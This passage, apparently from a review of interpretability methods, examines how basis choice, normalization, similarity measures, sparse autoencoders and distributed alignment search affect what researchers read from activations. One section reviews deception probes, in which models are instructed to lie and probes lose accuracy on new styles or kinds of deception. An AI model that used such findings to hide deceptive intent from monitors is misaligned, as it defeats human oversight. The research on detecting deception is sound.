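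In the example with v, the first coordinate went from 4 to 0 because layer 7 removed the information. If layer 7 had written (−4, 4), the first coordinate would also have dropped to 0, but the information would have moved to the second coordinate. A layer that moves information to a new direction has to cancel it along the old one, so we can't tell from a probe with a fixed direction whether the layer moved the information or erased it.

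*Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer might carry out gradient descent, one step per layer, while storing its intermediate solutions in a basis that rotates from layer to layer. Its predictions would be correct, but its activations would look disordered to anyone who compared the same coordinates across layers, and they could miss the algorithm.

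That example is hypothetical. Their experiments concern small transformers that see labelled points and must classify a new one. Renumbering the input features or the classes should make no real difference to this task, but ordinary training gave weights with little visible structure. Lutz and colleagues therefore trained other models in which every layer works on randomly reordered coordinates and then restores the order:

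$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \text{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top$$

Z holds one row per data point, and P randomly reorders the feature coordinates among themselves and the label coordinates among themselves. Drawing a new P on every run prevents the layer from relying on any particular coordinate. A fixed P would have no effect, since the layer's weights could absorb it.

The resulting weights were regular enough to infer a rule from them. Each layer computes how similar the labelled points are in features and labels, then adds to each point's features and label a weighted sum of the other points' features and labels, with more weight on similar points. Repeating this separates the classes. The constrained models behaved almost exactly like the ordinary ones. Averaged over five training runs of each kind, their probabilities for the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98.

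This is good evidence that the two kinds of model compute nearly the same function, but weaker evidence that the ordinary models follow the same steps, because many internal procedures can give the same outputs. The two kinds also responded similarly to changes in the examples and in the new point, which gives some support to the claim about steps. The models had a single attention head per layer and no MLPs or normalization, so the method may not carry over to language models.

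In Oskin's language models, the directions that represent concepts rotated together by about 29 degrees per layer. A rotation fitted to the residual stream without reference to those concepts predicted their positions in the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming they didn't move. A probe moved up one layer would keep about 87% of its signal, since the cosine of 29 degrees is 0.87. If every layer rotated the directions the same way, three layers would add up to 87 degrees and leave about 5% of the signal. Rotations in different planes would add up to a smaller angle.

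Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a feature read from the stream by a fixed matrix has to lie in the same subspace in every context, which limits how irregular the coordinates can be within one layer. If the reader is a vector w, the layer receives only w·h from the activation h, so any part of h perpendicular to w has no effect. A model therefore cannot store "French" in one direction for recipes and in an unrelated one for contracts if a single reader has to recognize both. The argument assumes that such a linear reader exists, and it applies to each reader separately, so layers 5 and 20, which have different readers, can use different directions.

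### How deception probes get their layer

To detect deception from a model's activations, researchers often train a probe at every layer and keep the one that works best. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, did this with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had written arguments for correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, and declined slightly after that.

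Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Kumar instructed the models to answer factual questions either honestly or deceptively, and trained probes on the stream at the last token of each answer. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how the best layer varied when Kumar repeatedly resampled the data.

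| Model | Layers | Chosen layer | AUROC | Best layer on resampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 8 | 0.999 | 13 (7 to 25) |
| 4B | 34 | 33 | 0.998 | 6 (1 to 32) |
| 12B | 48 | 23 | 0.999 | 31 (18 to 47) |
| 27B | 62 | 27 | 1.000 | 26 (9 to 61) |

The intervals cover most of each network, presumably because many layers score almost equally well. They neither confirm nor rule out a peak two thirds of the way through. When scores are this close to perfect, which layer scores best depends largely on chance variation in the sample.

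The chosen layers also depend on a rule that excludes the first 30% of each network. Kumar used this rule to avoid layers that might simply reflect the instructions, but included those layers in the resampling. Layer 8 of the 1B model is the earliest layer the rule allows. In the 4B model, resampling typically put the best layer at 6, which the rule excludes, and Kumar chose layer 33 instead.

The exclusion does not seem to have solved the problem. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. In both models that Kumar checked, the probes scored these cases as high as real lies, so the probes may be detecting the instruction to deceive. If so, the layer with the highest AUROC is the one where that instruction is easiest to read.

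Probes from layers that perform equally well on the original data can perform differently on new data. Kumar tested the 27B probe from layer 27 on answers in eight other styles, such as pirate talk and slang, and its average AUROC fell to 0.485, about chance. In a later experiment, a probe trained on the same kind of data but from layer 34 averaged about 0.92 on the same eight styles. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, but that may be only part of the explanation. The 4B probe also improved between the two experiments, from 0.759 to about 0.91, and Kumar mentions a change of layer only for the 27B model. Either way, the claim that the largest model's probes fail when the style changes does not hold for every layer.

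Kumar also tested whether probes fail on kinds of deception they were not trained on because they read the wrong layer. In the 27B model, the probes' average AUROC on these kinds was 0.602. Moving the probes to the layer that suited the new kind, without retraining them, lowered this to 0.441. Retraining them at that layer on their original data raised it only to 0.574. A probe's direction is therefore specific to its layer, but switching to a better layer did not help the probes recognize other kinds of deception.

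Picking the best of dozens of layers also inflates the reported score if the same data are used to pick the layer and to test the probe. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) avoids this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer on one part of the data and tests the probe on another. This removes the inflation, but when layers score nearly the same, the choice of layer still isn't evidence about where the model represents deception.

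A layer that is good for detection may be a poor place to intervene. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, flattery and the recognition of high-stakes situations in Llama 3.1 8B. They read directions in the residual stream and also added them to it to change the model's behaviour. Adding a direction sometimes worked best at a much earlier layer than reading it did. One plausible reason is that an added direction needs enough later layers to act on it, while a probe benefits from what earlier layers have computed. The best layer for detection therefore doesn't show where the model makes its decision.

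### Several residual streams at once

In all of these studies, "the residual stream at layer L" is unambiguous because the models have only one residual stream per token. Some newer designs, called hyper-connections, keep several in parallel. Before each layer, the model combines the streams into one vector with learned weights. It then adds the layer's output to every stream, again with learned weights, and mixes the streams with one another.

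Suppose a token has two streams, (1, 4) and (3, 0), and the next layer weights each by 0.5. That layer receives (2, 2), while the sum of the streams is (4, 4). If the layer after it weighted the same streams by 0.9 and 0.1, it would receive (1.2, 3.6). A researcher could record either stream, their sum, or the input to a particular layer, and a probe trained on one of these may not work on another.

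The separate streams may be no more meaningful than the separate coordinates of an ordinary stream. If nothing restricts the weights that combine and mix the two streams, an engineer can replace the streams with their sum and difference and adjust the weights so that every layer receives the same input as before. A layer's input is therefore safer to record than the separate streams, though it shows only what that layer takes from them, not everything they carry forward.

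## How normalization and the choice of distance change what is read

Two researchers who record at the same layer can still get different numbers, because the model, the software or the researchers may rescale an activation before anyone measures it. The table lists the common rescalings. Its last column refers to the angles between the activations of different tokens, which researchers usually report as cosines.

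| Rescaling | Who applies it | Changes angles? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing each vector by its own root mean square or standard deviation | The model | No |
| Subtracting the mean of the vector's coordinates (centring) | LayerNorm, or software that folds this step into the writers | Yes |
| Multiplying each coordinate by its gain | The model, unless software has folded the gains into the next weights | Yes |
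| Dividing all vectors by their average length in a dataset | The researcher, often before training an SAE | No |
| Standardizing each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a dataset | The researcher | Yes |
| Whitening, which equalizes the variation in all directions | The researcher | Yes |

Dividing activations by their average length can change what an SAE learns, even though it scales every vector by the same factor. A common training objective adds the squared reconstruction error to a penalty on the sum of the feature values. Doubling the activations quadruples the error but only doubles the penalty, so the same penalty setting produces a less sparse dictionary. Dividing by the average length lets researchers use similar settings at layers with very different scales.

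Scale also matters when researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, compare two steering methods. Contrastive Activation Addition scales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, whereas Activation Addition uses the difference between two activations without rescaling it. A steering strength of 2 can therefore produce a different displacement in each method.

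### One model, two sets of numbers

TransformerLens has changed how it processes weights by default. When its older interface, HookedTransformer, loads a LayerNorm model, it folds the gains into the next weights and centres the weights that write to the residual stream. TransformerBridge, the interface recommended in version 3.0, keeps the weights as Hugging Face distributes them. Its activations therefore match Hugging Face's and differ from HookedTransformer's, but a compatibility mode restores the old values.

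According to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, the older interface centres the embedding tables and output matrices by subtracting the mean. This does not change the output of a LayerNorm model, but it would change the output of an RMSNorm model, where only the gains can be folded into the weights.

An invented example with two tokens shows the effect. The model's residual stream has four coordinates, and its LayerNorm has gains of (1, 5, 1, 1) and no offset.

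| Weights | Hook point | First token | Second token | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As distributed | Stream | (9, 3, 1, −5) | (3, 9, −5, 1) | 0.38 |
| As distributed | After normalization | (1.4, 1, −0.2, −1.4) | (0.2, 7, −1.4, −0.2) | 0.49 |
| Folded and centred | Stream | (7, 1, −1, −7) | (1, 7, −7, −1) | 0.28 |
| Folded and centred | After normalization | (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, −1.4) | (0.2, 1.4, −1.4, −0.2) | 0.28 |

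The predictions are the same in every row. With the distributed weights, the cosine in the stream is higher because both tokens have a mean of 2, which no layer uses. After normalization it is higher still because the gain of 5 gives the second coordinate more weight. With the processed weights, the cosine is the same before and after normalization because normalization only divides each vector by a number.

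A probe can also give different results on the two versions. The probe (1, 1, 0, 0) returns 12 for the first token's stream with the distributed weights and 8 with the processed ones. Anyone who reuses a probe or compares published values therefore needs to know how the original researcher loaded the model.

Two tools used together can also apply the same step twice. The documentation for Tuned Lens, a package for training and using tuned lenses, tells users to switch off folding when they load GPT-2 through the older TransformerLens interface, because the lens applies the final normalization itself. If the gains were in both the lens and the unembedding, a gain of 5 would act as a gain of 25.

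### A stretch that changes similarity but not the output

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If an engineer stretches the first axis by 3, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. A linear reader with weights (3, 1) takes dot products with the original vectors and returns 4 and 2. Dividing its first weight by 3 gives a reader that returns the same values for the stretched vectors, so the next layer receives the same input as before.

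The stretch also changes which vectors are neighbours. Before it, (1, 1) is more similar to (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, than to (1, −1). Afterwards, the stretched (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.32 with (0, 1) and is more similar to the stretched (1, −1).

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested this on a two-layer MLP trained on handwritten digits and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Cain multiplied the activations of a hidden layer by an invertible matrix and the weights of the final classifier by its inverse. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average for the digits and by 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

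Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The overlap, measured as the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with this overlap share about 8.4 entries, so about 16% of each list changed, not about 28% as Cain concludes.

The effect grew with D's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 20, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the CIFAR-10 images. When the condition number was 1, D was a rotation and the cosines did not change.

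Cain's conclusion that cosine similarity "is not an intrinsic property of learned representations" is too broad for a transformer's residual stream. A stream that every layer normalizes allows only rotations and uniform stretches, which have a condition number of 1 and preserve cosines. Cain did not test transformers and acknowledges that normalization and residual connections may restrict the choice of coordinates. Even in the small classifiers, the architecture may not allow D. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, the earlier weights generally cannot absorb D, so the altered network needs an extra matrix.

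The result does apply to activations recorded after a normalization. The gains stretch each axis by a different factor, as D can, and folding them into the next readers compensates for this. In the example with two tokens, the gains have a condition number of 5 and raise the cosine from 0.28 to 0.49. Leaving the gains out is the better default for measuring similarity, because the cosines then agree with those in the stream (after centring, if the model has LayerNorm).

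Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since training produced a single set of weights. But they argue that if an angle differs between sets of weights that compute the same function, a researcher has to show that it is stable across training runs before drawing a more general conclusion from it.

Another response is to use only measures that no invertible map can change, such as canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching linear combinations in two sets of activations. Yao and colleagues explain that such a measure generally cannot distinguish two networks if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. Cain mentions centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs, as a relatively stable measure. But Yao and colleagues show that only rotations and uniform stretches leave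 its usual linear version unchanged, so it has the same weakness as cosine similarity.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless gives some theoretical support for interpreting cosines. It proves that, under certain hypotheses, cosine similarity reflects how a feature's values relate to one another, such as which are close together. Whether this holds in practice depends on what else contributes to the cosine.

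### When one coordinate determines the similarity

If (1, 1) and (1, −1) each gain a third coordinate of 20, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.995, although they differ as much as before in the other two. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate,

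$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

so they could calculate how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed. In layer 11 of XLNet, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine of 0.981, and a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of it.

A coordinate that was equally large for every token would raise all cosines but might leave their ranking much the same. To test whether the top coordinate also affected the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones, so the removed coordinate had largely determined which tokens looked similar. Such coordinates responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text.

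Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting these coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predictions. They did this by zeroing the coordinate's gain and offset, which removes it from the normalization's output but leaves it in the calculation of the divisor. The test therefore could not detect whether the model used the coordinate to shrink the others, and later work on outliers supports that role. A coordinate can dominate the cosines and be necessary to the model while carrying little information about the text.

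Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardize the activations. They compared the models' cosine similarities for pairs of words with human similarity ratings. Standardizing improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Earlier researchers had reported that the last layers match human ratings poorly, but after standardization those layers did about as well as the middle ones, or better.

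Standardization depends on the basis. Subtracting the average activation works in any basis, but dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation suppresses an outlier only if it lines up with a coordinate. In a rotated copy of the model, the outlier would contribute a little to every coordinate, and the division would hardly weaken it. The original and the rotated copy would have the same cosine similarities before standardization but different ones after it. Standardization worked because training with Adam tends to align outliers with stored coordinates.

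### Whitening

Whitening can suppress an outlier in any direction. It multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in all directions. Suppose a dataset consists of (1, 1), (1, −1) and their negatives. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 gives it nine times the variance of the second and raises the cosine between the first two vectors from 0 to 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, which returns the cosine to 0.

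The same happens with any invertible map, as long as one recalculates Σ afterwards, which is why Cain suggests whitened coordinates as a standard choice. However, whitening makes the result depend on the data used to estimate Σ instead of on the coordinates. For example, the cosine between two activations may change if a researcher estimates Σ from Python code instead of news articles.

Whitening also treats all directions as equally important, however little the activations vary along them. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the least variable direction almost 50 times as much as the most variable one. If the small variation is noise, it then counts as much as the signal. Σ contains no information about the later layers, so whitening cannot distinguish directions those layers use from directions they don't.

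### Perpendicular directions for independent concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, base their distance on the meanings of words. They study the last step of a language model, where λ is the vector that the unembedding reads for a context x and γ is the unembedding row for a token y:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y))$$

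Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all probabilities unchanged. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues argue that it does not determine an inner product, the operation used to calculate lengths and angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same argument. In a real transformer, the final normalization can supply only some of these maps, because its gains stretch only the stored axes. But an engineer can still change the angles by first rotating the stream and then choosing new gains.

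Park and colleagues propose that concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English or French and male or female, should have perpendicular directions. To avoid having to list thousands of concepts, they add an assumption about vocabulary. If one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to what they call the causal inner product:

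$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

Park and colleagues' inner product is the ordinary inner product after whitening the unembedding rows. Their two assumptions do not fully determine it. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, and making d directions mutually perpendicular fixes all but d of them. Park and colleagues set the remaining d to 1 and say they have no principle for this choice.

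They tested the result on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, and most pairs were nearly perpendicular. They also steered the model after the words "Long live the". Adding a male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely than "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". The steering test is not separate evidence of perpendicularity, because at the last step the change in the odds of "King" against "king" depends only on the causal inner product between the male-to-female direction and the difference between the rows for those two words.

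*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) shows that perpendicularity is weak evidence. The paper applies the method of *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* to cases where it should have failed. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated objects, such as toasters and penguins, gave similar results, and so did an untrained unembedding. Random directions in d dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.016 in Llama 2 7B, and whitening pushes the token vectors further apart.

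Pairs of concepts that are not perpendicular could be more informative, but some overlap by construction. The English–French and French–German directions both use French words, so they would share a component even if the unembedding were random. The overlap between the capitalization direction and every language pair except French–Spanish is more interesting. Park and colleagues suggest that French–Spanish is an exception because the two languages have similar capitalization rules. They did not apply the causal inner product to intermediate layers.

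### Distance as an effect on the output

Two activations can also be considered close if swapping them hardly changes what the model computes next. Yao and colleagues develop this idea for the keys in an attention head, where the cosine similarity between keys depends on the basis. Their example is KeyDiff, a 2025 method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity.

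Suppose a head uses the queries (1, 0) and (0, 2) equally often and has the keys (2, 1) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0.45. An engineer can multiply the first coordinate of every query by ten and divide that of every key by ten. The attention scores stay the same, but the keys become (0.2, 1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.98. KeyDiff would now treat them as near duplicates. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they propose a distance that avoids this problem:

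$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \text{average over queries of } \big(q^\top (k_1 - k_2)\big)^2$$

The squared distance d² is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. In both versions of the head, the score changes by 2 for one query and by 0 for the other, so d² is 2. The distance relies on the sampled queries being typical of those the head receives, and it doesn't measure what the head's output does later.

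Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, apply the same idea to the model's prediction. They measure the distance between two final activations by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a step that raises one token's score by 1 can have very different effects:

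| Lead of the token's score before the step | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.0025 |

Moving the activation by the same vector covers the same Euclidean distance in both cases, but the effect on the prediction is about 50 times smaller in the second row. Whitening and the causal inner product cannot capture this difference either, because each uses the same matrix at every activation.

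Park and colleagues use this distance to reduce the side effects of steering. In Gemma 3 4B, they tried to change the next word from a base verb such as "maintain" to a third-person form such as "maintains". Adding the probe's direction to the activation also made the unrelated word "to" more likely. They then applied the change to a different set of coordinates, the average of the unembedding rows weighted by each token's probability. This moved probability more directly from "maintain" to "maintains". They prove that the method disturbs other concepts as little as possible, assuming that the probe is accurate for every activation and that the target concept varies independently of the rest of the output.

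Distances based on a model's output come closest to measuring what the model does with an activation, but a researcher must still decide which effect matters. The KL distance treats two final activations as identical if they give the same next-token probabilities, even if earlier layers encode different plans for the rest of the text. It also applies directly only to activations that a softmax turns into probabilities. To find the effect of a residual stream activation halfway through the network, a researcher would have to run the remaining layers, and the result could change with the surrounding text.

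## Whether a learned basis removes the choice

Whitening uses the data to set the scale of each direction. Researchers have hoped to choose the basis in a similar way, by having a training procedure find the directions a model uses instead of picking them by hand. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for such directions in recorded activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses experiments on the model to search for directions along which replacing the activation's values changes the output in a predicted way. Both methods free the analyst from the standard basis, but each depends on assumptions that the standard basis does not need.

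### Rotated data and the SAE's loss

An SAE processes an activation x in two steps:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of f are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than x has coordinates. The function σ, for example ReLU, makes most of them zero and none negative. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training minimizes a loss that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write, apart from an optional extra term, as

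$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

S(f) penalizes active latents, often by the sum of their values, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error.

Suppose someone rotates all the activations by R. Rotating the SAE's encoder weights, decoder weights and decoder bias to match, as one can with a transformer's weights, keeps the latents the same and rotates the reconstruction error without changing its length. So every SAE for the original data has a counterpart for the rotated data with the same latents and loss. The loss therefore does not favour the stored axes, but they can still affect which SAE training finds, because Adam's steps depend on the coordinates of the SAE's weights.

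The loss favours sparsity, which can select directions that nobody would call basic. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). With separate latents, the SAE needs two values of 1, for a penalty of 2. With a single latent for the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs one value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly. The loss is therefore lower with the "blue square" latent whenever the dictionary has room for it, even if colour and shape vary independently.

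### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, which they define as a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents.

One test of completeness was to insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. A latent should reduce the error if it carries new information and increase it if it repeats what the smaller SAE already has. Latents whose cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were below that threshold for all 768 latents in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the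 smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

In the range of sizes tested, there was no sign that a large enough dictionary stops leaving things out. The mean squared error fell with every increase in size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44.

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE to test whether its latents can be broken down further. One trained on an SAE with 49,152 latents had 2,304 latents of its own and used about four of them per direction. It represented a latent for Albert Einstein as a combination of science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

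The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. The decomposition also shows only how the directions resemble one another. A model could use its direction for Einstein as a single unit in its computations even if that direction lies near those for other scientists. Still, the result makes it hard to defend any one dictionary size as correct, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and keeping the one that suits the task.

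### The same model with a different random start

SAEs of the same size can still learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their initial weights. Because the activations came from the same model, a rotation could not explain any difference between the SAEs.

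Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with one in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

| Model the SAEs read | Latents per SAE | Shared between two seeds |
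|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 32,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it would be active.

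Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. Their experiments show that a single run does not produce such a list, but one could still exist, since the training could be at fault. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from SAEs that have not finished learning. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, whereas one would expect them to overlap more if each SAE were learning features from a fixed list and the larger ones were closer to completing it.

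The low figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latents and set the rest to zero. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents agreed more across seeds, and earlier work on smaller SAEs of this type had found over 90% of latents shared. However, a dictionary can still be wrong when seeds agree, because an SAE could miss the same concept every time.

### What each encoder can detect

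A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, where w·x + b is positive. Suppose a model stores small, medium and large objects at 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent can be active for only large objects, or for medium and large ones, but not for only medium ones. A researcher who looks through the SAE's latents will therefore not find one for "medium", even if the SAE reconstructs all three sizes perfectly.

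*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) identifies what several kinds of SAE assume about the structure of concepts. ReLU SAEs need each concept to be separable from the others by a flat boundary. So do JumpReLU SAEs, which set a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. TopK SAEs can separate concepts by angle, but they use the same number of latents for every input and so assume that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

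They first tested this on artificial clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which a straight line could separate from the rest. They scored latents by F1, which combines the fraction of a concept's points that a latent responds to with the fraction of its responses that are correct. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached the maximum score of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. A latent scores 0.5 if, for example, it responds to every point in the right cluster and to twice as many points outside it.

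A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. With k set to 8, they would have reached 80% only for the six-dimensional cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE without these limits, which compares an activation's distances to a set of learned reference points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but it has its own assumption, that concepts lie at a distance from one another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the alternatives as treating concepts as directions or as points. An SAE that treats them as directions can extend a reconstruction any distance along the directions it uses, while one that treats them as points has to keep the reconstruction between those points.

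The artificial clusters were designed to violate the assumptions, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. SpaDE also had the most specific latents on activations from DINOv2, an image model, for ten classes of photographs. But each photograph belonged to only one class, which favours a method that looks for separate clusters. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that concepts that occur together may behave differently.

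### Learning a rotation by swapping activations

DAS tests whether the model uses a direction as part of the search for it, which SAE training does not do. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network carries out. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy part of the source's activation into the base's, and compare the new output with the algorithm's output when one of its variables is copied in the same way.

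One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The algorithm has one variable for p and one for q. In the table, the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). Copying p from the source should change the output to "true".

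| Coordinates used for the swap | Base | Source | After swapping the first coordinate | Sum of hidden values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | False |
| Turned back by 20 degrees | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.88 | True |

A researcher who tested only the stored coordinates would conclude that the network has no separate variable for p. Geiger and colleagues point out that this negative result would come from an arbitrary choice of basis.

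In a real network nobody knows the right angle, so DAS learns it. If M is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to be swapped and zeros elsewhere, the edited activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top \big[(I - M)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + M\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Gradient descent adjusts R, while the network's weights stay fixed, to make the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

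Geiger and colleagues tested a learned rotation on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both "true". The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality, then compares the results. At the first hidden layer, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy in the best setting, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. But the rotation never exceeded 67% at the second layer and was at about chance at the third, so the choice of layer still mattered.

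The researcher must also choose how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a version that learns this number along with the rotation, but the researcher must still supply the hypothesis.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), perfect accuracy means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. More than one algorithm can come close to this. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. Searching inside that subspace, they split it almost perfectly (98%) into one part for each word. BERT was apparently storing the two words there, not the relation between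 them. The same search found no such parts in the network that handles pairs of objects.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the task at chance. In small networks DAS could not raise the accuracy, and they take this as a sign that it cannot create new behaviour from random structure. But it did raise the accuracy in networks whose hidden layer was far wider than the input. This suggests the opposite, because the search found directions that gave the desired output in networks that had learned nothing. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of learned structure when the same search fails on an untrained network of the same width.

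### When a swap creates the effect it is meant to find

Even in a trained network, a successful swap can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a direction made of two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two inputs, but no later layer uses it. The other would affect the output but has the same value on both inputs.

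Suppose two neurons with activations n₁ and n₂ write the same vector w to the residual stream, so the layer's output is (n₁ + n₂)w. Suppose also that more of w makes the answer "Paris" more likely.

| Situation | Neurons (n₁, n₂) | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, about Paris | (4, 0) | 4w |
| Prompt B, about Rome | (0, 4) | 4w |
| Prompt B with n₁ copied from A | (4, 4) | 8w |
| Prompt A with n₁ copied from B | (0, 0) | 0 |
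| Prompt B with both neurons copied from A | (4, 0) | 4w |

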